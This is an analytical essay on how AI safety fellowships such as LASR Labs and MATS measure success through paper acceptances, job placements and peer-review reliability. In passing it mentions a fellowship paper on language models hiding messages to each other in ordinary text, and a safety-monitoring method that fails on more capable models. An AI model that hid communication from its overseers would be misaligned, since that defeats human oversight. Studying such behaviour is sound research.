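# Measuring AI safety fellowships by paper acceptances and job placements

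## What do LASR Labs and MATS report about their fellows?

An AI safety fellowship is a selective programme, usually about three months long, in which participants work with a mentor or supervisor on research to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence. Some participants are undergraduates, while others have a doctorate or years in industry and want to change field. They typically receive a stipend, and philanthropic funders pay for much of it. After a cohort (the participants in one round) finishes, the organisers often publish how many of its papers were accepted somewhere and how many of its members found work in the field.

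LASR Labs and MATS are two of the better-known fellowships, and they work differently. LASR (London AI Safety Research) Labs puts participants into teams of three or four, and each team writes one academic-style paper supervised by an experienced researcher. The programme runs for 13 weeks, full time and in person. In the first week, participants study, criticise and rank a handful of projects, and LASR then forms the teams. They spend the other 12 weeks doing the research and writing and submitting the paper. Supervisors have come from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), the evaluation group Apollo Research and several universities.

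MATS began as the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program and works mainly from Berkeley and London. MATS's *Winter 2024* page describes the main programme as ten to twelve weeks of full-time work with one or more mentors, on projects that fellows pursue independently rather than in fixed teams. Many stay on for a funded extension of six to twelve months. MATS is also much bigger, with 63 scholars and 20 mentors in the winter of 2023–24. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an unsigned working analysis of the programme's selection data, reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026 and about 120 got offers.

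### Papers, jobs and research impact

Both programmes rely on three steps. The fellow produces an output, usually a paper. The paper, and the skills that went into it, help the fellow reach an outcome, which is a job in AI safety. The job then leads to research impact, meaning a reduction in the risks from AI. LASR describes the first step when it says it wants participants to leave with a published result that shows employers they can do research. Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program*, the notice of a £230,010 grant, describes LASR's purpose as the second step, helping people move into full-time AI safety careers.

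Research impact can't be measured directly, so the programmes count papers and jobs as proxies for it. These proxies are attractive because a funder or employer with no expertise in the research can recognise and count them. Plenty of good work can't be counted this way. When MATS invited experienced researchers to apply for a longer residency in August 2026, it ranked the quality of their work above formal publications and added that many of its strongest candidates had done their best work confidentially or never published it. LASR tells applicants that "two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter".

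The counterfactual is what would have happened without the fellowship. If a fellow would have written a similar paper anyway, or got the same job three months later, the fellowship contributed much less than the paper or job suggests.

### LASR's papers, year by year

LASR Labs says in a later recruitment post that it ran its 2023 round under an earlier name. That summer, AI Safety Hub organised five groups of three to five people, who were unpaid because money was short. One group designed ways to stop learning agents from colluding in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and another compared 17 ways of specifying a task for a reinforcement-learning system. When AI Safety Hub wrote up the results, three groups had papers in workshops at NeurIPS, one of the leading machine-learning conferences, and the other two were waiting to hear from reviewers. A workshop is a smaller event attached to a conference,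 with a separate and usually lighter review than the main programme.

By the spring of 2025, LASR Labs reported that four of its five 2023 groups had papers at NeurIPS workshops or at ICLR, another leading conference. The rate had risen from 60% to 80% only because more decisions had come in. The 80% counts workshop papers and a conference paper together, though they had to meet different acceptance standards. For 2024 the rate was 100%. NeurIPS workshops accepted all five papers, including one on how sparse autoencoders (tools for finding concepts inside a neural network) split and absorb features, and one on language models that hide messages to each other in ordinary text.

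LASR's acceptance rate then fell to 50%, though its record arguably improved. In its call for summer 2026, LASR Labs reported that NeurIPS had accepted half of the papers from the spring 2025 cohort, and that LASR had an oral there, a talk slot given to a small share of accepted papers. The later call for winter 2027 mentions three papers in the main conference of NeurIPS 2025, including the oral, and a best-paper award at an ICML workshop. If the 50% refers to the main conference, as seems likely, it is harder to achieve than five workshop papers out of five, so comparing the percentages alone would be misleading.

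LASR does not give the number of papers behind the 50%, but it was probably four. A typical LASR cohort has 12 to 16 people, so teams of three or four would produce three to five papers, and four is the only even number in that range. If all three NeurIPS papers came from that cohort, however, there were six. Reversing one acceptance decision would move the rate by 25 percentage points with four papers, or 17 with six. If each of four papers had an even chance of acceptance, the cohort would finish at 25% or below about three times in ten, and at 75% or above just as often, with no difference in the quality of the work. How much of an acceptance is luck depends on the reliability of peer review. Rates from single LASR cohorts are too noisy to rank one year against another.

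### "90% of alumni"

LASR's other main claim is about placements, meaning moves into work that the programme counts as AI safety. In its post for summer 2025, LASR named some employers but gave no percentage. In both 2026 posts, it states that 90% of alumni from previous cohorts have gone on to work in AI safety or security. It does not define that work or give the number of alumni or the date of the count.

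The employers LASR lists suggest a broad definition. They include the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo and OpenAI's team for evaluating dangerous capabilities, but also the EU's AI Act office, which is a regulator, and Coefficient Giving, which is a grantmaker. Jobs at the last two may be excellent placements, but they are not technical research jobs. LASR adds that many alumni kept working with their supervisors or are doing safety research in a PhD. It doesn't say whether the 90% includes these people, or whether a three-month contract would count the same as a permanent post.

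The 90% figure could well be right. Each round has only a dozen or so people, so LASR's staff can probably say from memory where nearly everyone went. But outsiders cannot check the figure, and LASR has most reason to be upbeat when it is recruiting. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, found the figure only in recruitment posts and found no published retrospective from LASR.

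### The MATS alumni survey of 2024

MATS has published more about its method, which makes its figures easier to criticise. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 78% described their current work as AI alignment (trying to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or the related field of AI control.

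That 78% combines the roughly 49% who were working or interning on alignment or control with the 29% who were doing alignment research independently. Independent research might mean a funded project with regular collaborators, or living on short grants between applications. One respondent had applied for safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful to continue with. The 49% is the more relevant figure for a funder who cares about fellows getting jobs or internships, but one who cares about research getting done under any arrangement could reasonably use the whole 78%.

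Respondents chose their own category, and the categories aren't clearly separated. The longer list of answers in MATS's forum version includes three alumni who chose "capabilities", meaning work that makes AI more powerful. One was working on "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic, and another was helping start-ups meant to improve safety. Only one of the three replied early enough to be included in the statistics.

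Of the respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the field's discussion happens; 45% had one. "Published" is therefore a much lower bar here than "accepted" in LASR's posts, so the 68% should not be compared with LASR's 50%. Coincidentally, 78% again said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and MATS does not report how many chose it. Smaller shares reported more specific effects. Ten per cent said MATS had brought the publication forward by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% thought it had made the work much better.

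If the 72 replies represent 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 did not reply. The 78% of respondents in alignment work amounts to about 56 people. From the survey alone, the share of all alumni in alignment work could be anywhere from 36% (56 of 157), if none of the 85 were in alignment work, to 90% (141 of 157), if all of them were.

Neither extreme is believable. If the 72 respondents were a random sample of the 157 alumni, the margin of error would be about seven points either way. But alumni chose whether to answer the survey, and those whose careers went to plan were probably more likely to do so. If the alumni who didn't respond were in alignment work at half the rate of those who did, the overall share would be about 57%. According to an unsigned analysis of a later MATS survey, which had 123 respondents in the third quarter of 2025, the sample leans towards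 engaged and successful alumni, so the results are better read as an upper bound. MATS called the 2024 job data incomplete and said it was tracing each alumnus separately, mostly from public information. That is the right remedy because it doesn't depend on alumni filling in a form.

### MATS's newer figures

In its call for the summer of 2026, MATS reported 446 fellows, more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations, an organisational h-index of 37, and about 80% of alumni working directly in AI safety or security. The h-index is the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each, so 37 MATS papers had at least 37 citations each.

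The index was created to compare individual scientists, and it is an odd measure for an organisation that adds a hundred authors at a time. It practically never falls, and it tends to rise with every cohort even if the typical paper gets no better. Its advantage over a raw citation total is that a single famous paper cannot inflate it. MATS evidently has a few dozen papers that other researchers use, or at least cite.

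MATS gives the same figures in its autumn 2025 call, in its call with a June 2026 deadline, and on its current application page.

| Source | Papers | Citations | h-index | Alumni in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2025 | 115+ | 5,200+ | 32 | 80% of those who graduated before 2025 |
| MATS, call for summer 2026 | 150+ | 7,400+ | 37 | about 80% |
| MATS, call for autumn 2026 | 200+ | 12,300+ | not given | 80% of those who graduated before 2025 |
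| MATS, call for summer 2027 | 215+ | 17,000+ | 59 | 75% of those who graduated before 2026 |

Citations more than doubled while the number of papers grew by less than half. Much of that increase must come from older papers collecting citations as they age and from the field's fast growth, so it is weak evidence of how good the recent cohorts are. The paper count also depends on time. In the unsigned selection analysis, 26 of 42 fellows in one 2024 cohort had at least one tracked publication, against 12 of 87 in the ninth. According to the analysis, the two cohorts shouldn't be compared, because the earlier one had had about two years to publish and the later one about six months.

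The last column needs the most care because the MATS figures cover different groups of alumni. The call for summer 2026 gives "about 80% of alumni" with no qualification, while the mailing-list version from MATS (2025) limits the 80% to people who graduated before 2025. That restriction is sensible, since recent graduates have had little time to find a job, but a reader of the shorter version would not know that it leaves them out. The newest figure, 75%, covers everyone who graduated before 2026, so it may not show a decline. If, for example, the 2025 graduates make up a third of this larger group and the older alumni are still at 80%, then 65% of the 2025 graduates would be in the field so far, which could mean that some are still in extensions or still applying.

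MATS does not explain in these calls how it arrived at 80% or 75%, or whether independent researchers count, as they did in the 2024 figure of 78%. If MATS traced alumni one by one, these numbers are much better evidence than the survey, and they would suggest that the 85 who did not respond were not doing so badly. Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in a reply to Thomas-Walters that an updated impact analysis was under way, but it does not seem to have come out by early December 2026.

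### Reporting the work itself

Fellowships can report on a cohort without giving a paper acceptance rate or a job placement rate. GovAI runs fellowships in AI governance (the study of how laws, institutions and companies should manage AI) and publishes wrap-up posts about its fellows' work. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) introduces the January to April 2026 fellows and their projects but gives neither rate. GovAI describes the fellowship's purpose as deepening fellows' understanding, widening their network and building their skills and professional profile, and a count of papers would miss some of that.

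The drawback of GovAI's format is that judging a few dozen governance projects takes days and a good deal of expertise, whereas a funder with fifty applications to review can take in "90% of alumni" in a second. The format also doesn't prevent another kind of flattering selection, because the organisation that hosted a project can make it sound worthwhile in a short description, whatever its merits.

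## What does an accepted paper show about the research?

One reason to count accepted papers is that conference reviewers don't work for the fellowship and usually have no stake in its success. Their independence is valuable in a field where many researchers are friends and depend on the same few funders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes complaints that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability (the study of how neural networks work internally) ignore mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods. A reviewer from outside the field has a fair chance of recognizing those methods.

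A submission deadline also makes a team finish its work. Without a paper to write, a team could easily end a twelve-week fellowship with only half-run experiments and notes. Employers can read the finished paper, which tells them more than a line on a CV. When MATS asked its scholars in the winter of 2023–24 what obstacles they still faced to a career in AI safety, the biggest were publication record and funding.

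Many AI safety researchers skip peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much people can learn about the research from the reviewers' decision.

### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees. They re-examined the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). NeurIPS repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021, and Beygelzimer and colleagues found much the same result in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023).

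| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement if both had drawn lots | 39% | 35% |

The last row shows how much two committees would be expected to disagree if they accepted as many papers as the real committees did but chose them at random. The real committees disagreed only about a third less than that.

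The best-known result is that a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Acceptance is still informative, because a paper that one committee accepted had about a 50% chance with the other, roughly three times the 15 to 18% chance of a paper that the first committee rejected. These rates suggest that a second set of committees would have accepted one or two of the three NeurIPS papers that LASR reports, and might also have accepted a LASR paper that the first set rejected.

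Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since 2021. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, instead used public review scores from ICLR between 2017 and 2025 to simulate a second committee for each paper, and estimated that the two committees would disagree on 20 to 25% of papers. This is probably a little low, because the method gave 21.9% for NeurIPS 2021 with four reviewers per paper, while the true figure was 26.6% after Huang excluded withdrawn papers. Huang found no robust trend over the nine years, although submissions grew about 24-fold. Individual reviewers agree even less than committees do. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), which covers 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, reports that independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

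Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting whichever papers had the most references. So they looked at how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers seven years on. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones.

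That conclusion may be slightly too harsh. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a correlation tends to shrink when one of the two quantities hardly varies. Citations are also only a rough measure of a paper's influence. But the finding fits the modest view that an accepted paper is probably not weak. Cortes and Lawrence also warn against judging early-career researchers by their papers at top conferences, because luck has such a large effect on a short record. This warning applies especially to a fellow with only one submission.

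### Workshops and second attempts

Even within NeurIPS 2025, the standard for acceptance differed by track. The main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions (24.5%), according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The new track for position papers, which argue for a view, accepted only 40 of the 496 submissions it fully considered (about 8%).

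Workshops run their own reviewing, and there seems to be no published overall acceptance rate for them. LASR's record gives a rough idea. NeurIPS workshops accepted all five of LASR's submissions in 2024, while NeurIPS itself apparently accepted only half in 2025. If each 2024 paper had also had an even chance, the probability of all five getting in would have been about 3%. Perhaps the 2024 cohort was much stronger, but more likely workshops are easier to get into. A workshop can still be the right place for a three-month project, since its reviewers often specialise in the topic and can comment on unfinished work. But if a workshop accepts most of what it receives, acceptance shows only that a paper was not among the weakest submitted.

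Authors can also resubmit rejected papers. In the 2014 experiment, each committee accepted about 26% of the papers, but 39% were accepted by at least one of the two. In 2021 the figures were about 23% and 34%. A second attempt would therefore raise the success rate by about half, even if the papers didn't change. Resubmission is normal and often improves a paper. Cortes and Lawrence traced 427 of the 1,264 papers rejected in 2014 to other venues. But a fellowship that reports how many papers were accepted should say where, and after how many attempts, because its rate will climb for a year or two after the cohort finishes.

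### When AI helps to write the papers and the reviews

Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. The NeurIPS chairs write that they had to recruit less experienced reviewers and area chairs (who oversee the reviews of a group of papers). They also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end the discussion with the authors, then staying silent or critical in private.

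Some reviewers now leave the work to AI. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) covers an analysis of ICLR that classified 21% of the reviews as entirely AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. Detection software makes mistakes, but false positives probably don't explain much of the 21%, because a similar test labelled nearly all the reviews from 2022 as human. The ICLR analysis also found that 9% of the submitted papers were more than half AI text. NeurIPS (2026) set up an experiment on how reviewers use language models and how that affects their reviews.

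Careless use of AI gets through peer review. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that the detection company GPTZero checked 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found at least 100 made-up citations in 51 of them, or about 1% of the papers. A made-up citation doesn't make a paper's results false or show that AI wrote the whole paper. It does show that at least three reviewers can read a paper without checking whether its sources exist, or without minding that some don't.

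AI makes papers easier to write, which weakens them more as evidence about their authors than as research. Employers could once assume that someone who published an experiment could write the code, run it and explain the results. If AI did much of that work, an employer learns less about the fellow, even if the findings are just as useful. Acceptance at a main conference is still informative, because places remain scarce and rival authors have the same tools, but it increasingly reflects how well the fellow directs those tools. LASR Labs has adapted by offering fellows guidance on automating research and recommending the programme to people who want to develop that skill. As execution takes less effort, choosing what to work on makes up more of what a good researcher contributes.

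### A good answer to which question?

Reviewers consider a paper's choice of question. The 2014 NeurIPS instructions asked them to assess quality, clarity, originality and significance, and significance included whether other people were likely to use the ideas or build on them. But a paper can do well on all four criteria without making AI any safer.

Suppose one team finds a slightly more accurate way to locate concepts inside a small model, and another finds that a monitoring method several AI companies rely on stops working on more capable models. If both teams do careful experiments, the same conference might accept both papers. The second result could matter far more, but each paper would count as one acceptance.

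LASR Labs accepts this point, as its remark about equally well-executed projects shows. It says that choosing the question is often the highest-leverage decision in research, and it gives fellows a week to practise. It also says that learning to judge projects often takes many years, so much of the judgement must come from supervisors. Execution still matters, because a badly run study of an important question can mislead people who act on it.

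### Research plans and later publications at MATS

If reviewers of research plans and reviewers of papers looked for the same qualities, fellows with better plans should publish more. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* has some data on this. SRP and FRP are both names for the research plan that each fellow writes during the programme and reviewers score.

These data come from the same unsigned analysis as the publication counts by cohort, and its overview, MATS (2026), is dated 10 May 2026. The text looks machine-written, and some of its conclusions contradict its own numbers. For example, MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* states in a headline that application data explain less than 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings, but then gives 34% and 26% for two of the three cohorts. It is unclear whether MATS endorses the analysis. The tables are worth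 reading, but no conclusion should rest on them alone.

| | Cohort 7.0 | Cohort 8.0 | Cohort 9.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 76 | 100 | 87 |
| Plan score and having any publication | +0.08 | −0.03 | +0.04 |
| Plan score and number of publications | +0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

These are rank correlations, where 1 means that the two measures put fellows in exactly the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. All six are close to zero. With so few fellows, the margin of error for each cohort is about 0.2 either way, so a modest relationship could easily go undetected in a single cohort. Pooling all three would reduce the margin to about 0.12, which makes a strong relationship between the scores and publication unlikely.

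It doesn't follow that good plans have nothing to do with good research, because noise in either measure pushes a correlation towards zero. The standard formula is:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Reliability here means the share of a measure's variation that isn't noise. Suppose the true correlation between the quality of a plan and the quality of the resulting research is 0.5. If plan scores have a reliability of 0.4, and publication has a reliability of 0.2 as a measure of research quality, the measured correlation would be only 0.14. The MATS figures can't quite rule that out. Publication is an especially noisy measure for cohort 9.0, which had had only about six months to publish. All these fellows had also passed a competitive selection, which narrows the differences between them.

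The other explanation is that plan reviewers and conference reviewers reward different things, perhaps the importance of the question for plans and the quality of the execution for papers. The tables can't distinguish this explanation from noise.

Mentors' ratings are also a poor tool for finding out whether someone executes well but chooses badly, because they mostly reflect one overall impression. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* lists four things that mentors rate: domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. According to the MATS overview, a single factor accounts for 60 to 70% of the variation in the ratings, compared with about 25% if the four were unrelated. If every pair of ratings were equally correlated, that would imply a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between any two. Perhaps mentors who like a fellow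 rate them higher on everything, or perhaps good fellows tend to be good at most things.

### When acceptances become the target

A measure tends to become less informative once people have a reason to push it up, an observation known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose a funder will renew a fellowship's grant only if conferences or workshops accept three-quarters of its papers. Even staff who care a great deal about AI risk would then have reasons to change the fellowship in ways that raise its acceptance rate.

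A fellowship director who only needed acceptances might start by choosing topics with higher acceptance rates. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that ICLR papers with the same score had different chances of acceptance depending on their topic. Among papers that scored about 5 in 2026, the typical gap in acceptance rates between two topics was 6 percentage points. Ten fast-growing topics had an average acceptance rate of 32.5% that year, against about 25% for ten established topics that were growing slowly or shrinking. Xu and colleagues can't tell whether the papers in the favoured topics were better, but the director wouldn't have to know why the rates differed.

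Staff judged by paper acceptances would also favour short projects. A question that needs nine months is unlikely to produce a paper before a three-month cohort leaves, so they would choose questions that a team can finish in time, or split a large question into pieces that each make a paper. They would also send borderline papers to workshops and keep resubmitting papers until a venue accepted them.

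Negative results would suffer too. A team whose method fails could report the failure, but it might have a better chance of acceptance if it looked for a setting where the method works. The loss could be serious in AI safety, where it is often very useful to learn that a safeguard doesn't work. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and Critiques” Track*, a 2025 position paper, proposes a separate home for papers that find faults in earlier work. It acknowledges relying partly on anecdotes, because peer-reviewed evidence about such critiques is scarce.

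Finally, the staff could admit people who would have published anyway. MATS application data predict later publication moderately well. In a randomly chosen pair of one fellow who published and one who didn't, a statistical model gave the first the higher score 72 to 78% of the time. That range is probably too high, because the model was tested on the same few fellows used to build it. Still, a programme could probably raise its publication rate through admissions alone. In *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, which compares two MATS cohorts, Lermen suggests recruiting on something besides academic record, coding and machine-learning experience that is harder to Goodhart.

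Most of these choices can be sensible on their own, since short projects suit beginners and workshops suit early results. An outsider may therefore struggle to tell a programme that is chasing acceptances from one that is training novices well.

Nobody seems to have shown that fellowships' topics have shifted in this way, so the claim rests on an argument about incentives. Testing it would require classifying the projects of many cohorts and comparing programmes that faced different pressure to publish. There is also some evidence of pressure the other way. MATS has chosen mentors mainly on advisers' ratings, but took some with middling ratings to make the research more diverse. After the winter of 2023–24, it also planned more support for AI governance, which a programme trying to maximise machine-learning papers would be unlikely to do.

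### Legible and illegible problems

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, makes the stronger claim that work on easily recognised problems may do harm. Wei Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and so are unlikely to allow an AI system's release while the problem looks unsolved. Illegible problems are those they overlook or can't understand.

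Suppose a planned system has ten serious safety problems, and the company's leaders understand only six of them and will wait until those six look solved. A researcher who solves the sixth removes their last reason to wait, and the company releases the system with the other four unsolved. If the sixth had taken longer, there would have been more time to work on those four. Wei Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems, meaning those that leaders readily understand, has low or even negative expected value, and that making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* gives examples, including the chance that AI will favour attackers over defenders and the question of whether AI systems will be competent at philosophy.

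Wei Dai expects problems that are obscure to company leaders to be obscure to researchers and funders too, and conference reviewers are researchers. If that is right, a fellowship judged on acceptances would send most of its fellows to the problems where extra help is least useful.

Several people who replied to Wei Dai doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident with its chatbot, Grok. If companies release systems regardless, solving a legible problem just makes those systems safer. Wei Dai answered that the argument still applies to any problem that does hold up a release. That keeps the argument valid, but there may be very few such problems.

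Another reply was that legibility might correlate fairly well with importance, since some obscure problems are obscure because there isn't much to them, and moving scarce researchers onto them would be a waste. Others thought the idea was already implicit in how many safety researchers choose their work, and that the real disagreement is about which problems leaders already understand. Wei Dai also discusses a counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which is roughly that some legible problems are prerequisites for less legible ones, so solving them builds the knowledge and skills that the harder problems need.

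Christiano's point seems especially strong for fellowships. Someone with 13 weeks and no research experience may learn more from a well-defined problem than from an obscure philosophical one, and can move on to obscure problems afterwards. The claim that legible work does harm depends on leaders waiting, which seems doubtful. It is much easier to believe the weaker claim that counting acceptances undervalues work on problems few reviewers recognise, which doesn't depend on what leaders do.

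## Does a job in AI safety show that the fellowship worked?

Funders pay for fellowships so that more good people work on AI safety, or start sooner. Whether a placement is evidence of this depends on what would have happened without the fellowship. In her 2026 audit of talent programmes, Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, counts a placement as adding to the field only if the person would not otherwise have entered it and nobody equally good would otherwise have taken the post.

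Suppose a fellowship has 100 placements, and 70 of those people would have found work in AI safety anyway. Of the other 30, half took posts that the employer would otherwise have given to someone just as good. That leaves 15 placements in which the fellowship both brought someone into AI safety and gave the employer a better hire than it would otherwise have made.

If the fellowship also got the other 70 people into their jobs four months sooner, it added 280 months of work, or about 23 years. Whether this is more than the 15 additional people contribute depends on how many years of their work one counts.

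| Period counted | Work from the 15 added people | Work from 70 people starting four months sooner |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 15 years | 23 years |
| First five years | 75 years | 23 years |

Over a single year, the earlier starts are worth more than the added people, so speed matters a lot to anyone who expects the decisive period for AI to come very soon. But 23 years is a high estimate, because employers might not have left those posts empty for four months. If someone equally good would have covered half of them, the figure drops to about 12.

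The test is a little too strict. A fellow who is slightly better than the runner-up adds something, though less than a whole person's work. And if the runner-up takes another AI safety job that would have stayed vacant, the field has still gained someone. So the second part depends largely on whether AI safety is short of people or jobs.

### What 17 programmes publish

Thomas-Walters looked for evidence of this kind from 17 programmes, which included introductory courses and a remote mentoring scheme as well as MATS and LASR Labs. She used AI to search for and extract the findings, then checked every figure against the live page.

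| What the programme has published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, such as rejected applicants | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its results | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

The first row matters most because, without a comparison group, the only evidence about what would have happened otherwise is what participants believe. A search that begins with AI can miss a document, and one missed report would raise the count of programmes with a full cost per outcome from one to two. The count of zero for comparison groups is probably more reliable, since Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the audit at length and did not point to one.

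The audit has other limits. The 17 programmes are not all independent, since the list includes both Kairos and SPAR, the mentoring scheme Kairos runs. The cohort sizes may also be out of date. Thomas-Walters gives MATS 60 scholars, but it made about 120 offers for summer 2026. The evidence is also changing. ML4Good, a training organisation outside the 17, said the audit had nudged it to publish its own impact assessment, with a response rate and a full cost per outcome. The assessment has no comparison group yet, but ML4Good aims to have one for its next cohort.

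Only AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors warned that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so participants who became much more involved afterwards might have done so without it. Kidd suspected that the camp commissioned the assessment because its fundraising had largely failed, and that richer programmes had little incentive to do the same. If he is right, the richer programmes' funders weren't requiring published evidence.

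### What MATS alumni credit

The 2024 MATS survey has some of the best public evidence on causation. In it, 78% thought that a publication "possibly" or "probably" depended on MATS, and 24% said that one came sooner because of MATS, but these answers were not about jobs.

Of the respondents, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. Only 8% said MATS had made no contribution to their progress, while 49% credited it with better research or technical skills and 38% with credentials that employers recognise. These answers strongly suggest that MATS helped at least some of its alumni, but they don't show how many would have been hired anyway, perhaps after a few more applications.

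People also find it hard to judge what they would have done without a fellowship. One respondent who had organised two conferences reported that the conferences probably would not have happened without MATS, that MATS had sped them up by less than six months, and that it had sped them up by more than six months. The answers may have referred to different conferences, but an analyst can't combine them into one estimate.

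Thomas-Walters thought the most significant finding might be that 30% of the alumni would have joined MATS without any stipend. She reasoned that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. If so, MATS might be reporting how well it selects people as the effect of the programme. That suspicion is reasonable, but the 30% is weak evidence for it. Someone willing to work without pay may still have no mentor, collaborators or research to show an employer. The other 70% presumably needed at least some money.

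In MATS's later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, 32 respondents credited the programme with better skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Better skills improve a fellow's work no matter who would otherwise have had the job. A stronger CV or a good reference may only help a fellow beat another candidate, which benefits the fellow but might add nothing to the field.

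### Speed, and the case for MATS

Kidd mainly replied that Thomas-Walters was judging MATS against a goal it doesn't have. MATS aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and it deliberately picks the strongest applicants. It doesn't need all of them to be people who would never have entered the field otherwise, although Kidd says many of its alumni are. In the invented example, helping the 70 people start sooner would be part of what MATS is trying to do.

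He also argued that MATS fellows would presumably have taken a full-time job at an organisation such as Apollo Research or the UK AI Security Institute if they could have had one, because MATS pays less and carries less prestige. This is a good argument that they couldn't have had such a job when they joined, but it doesn't rule out an offer four months later, so the size of the acceleration still matters. Thomas-Walters replied that his framing makes the effect easier to study, because anyone can observe how long people take to reach their first job.

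Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), thinks he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but he credits a career grant and the GovAI fellowship with making him useful much faster. His account appears in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) by Asya Bergal, who works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds MATS and similar programmes.

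Marius Hobbhahn's account is harder to fit into the two-part test. He had taken a machine-learning master's and begun a PhD to prepare for AI safety work, and he already had a grant for safety research when he joined MATS in early 2023, so under the first part of the test MATS gets no credit for his entering the field. But Hobbhahn told Bergal that "Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", because he developed a research agenda and found Apollo's first members there. He may be wrong about what was essential, and he also credits grants and advice from other people. If he is even roughly right, though, MATS helped to create an organisation that now employs other fellowships' alumni, while a placement count would record only that Hobbhahn has a job.

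Kidd says that results on this scale, such as new organisations, leading roles and research that defines a field, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear after the programme. He thinks the world may have only a few years before AI matches people in all areas, so 18 months is a long time to wait for an answer. MATS also can't freely change whom it admits for the sake of a study, because its mentors are unpaid volunteers who choose their own fellows, and the best mentors want to work only with the best applicants. Kidd regards mentors as MATS's main client and strong mentors as much rarer than strong fellows, so he is very reluctant to waste their time. These are serious objections to admitting people at random, but much weaker objections to following up people whom mentors have already accepted or rejected.

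### The evaluations nobody else can read

According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail but never published the investigations. He expects that its staff may judge AI safety programmes better than an independent evaluator would. The programmes' final goal is to lower the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly, and experts disagree about whether even well-known work has helped. He gave the example of training models on human feedback, a standard way of making them follow instructions. A general-purpose evaluator could count papers and jobs correctly and still misjudge whether the work lowered that risk.

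Others in the discussion replied that choosing good grants and measuring a programme's effect are different skills, and that publishing the evaluations would let other donors use them and critics find mistakes. Kidd agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better than an internal one, but thought such a team would be hard to hire. The private evaluations should make outsiders slower to assume that MATS's main funder gives money blindly, but outsiders still can't learn from them how many fellows would have found jobs anyway.

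Bergal has published some of Coefficient Giving's evidence. In 2023 her team asked 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to do so, what had most influenced their careers. Without being prompted, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was funding among their top four influences. University groups were named most often, by 25%, and MATS by only six people (2%). The figure for MATS is probably low partly because the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and MATS ran its first programme in the winter of 2021–22.

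Bergal acknowledges that her team found some of the respondents through organisations it might be evaluating, and that a survey from a funder may prompt people to think of what that funder supports. The 60% is also hard to use for judging placements because the survey covered people who had entered the field or were likely to, so it doesn't show how many others went through the same programmes and ended up elsewhere.

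### Choosing people for employers

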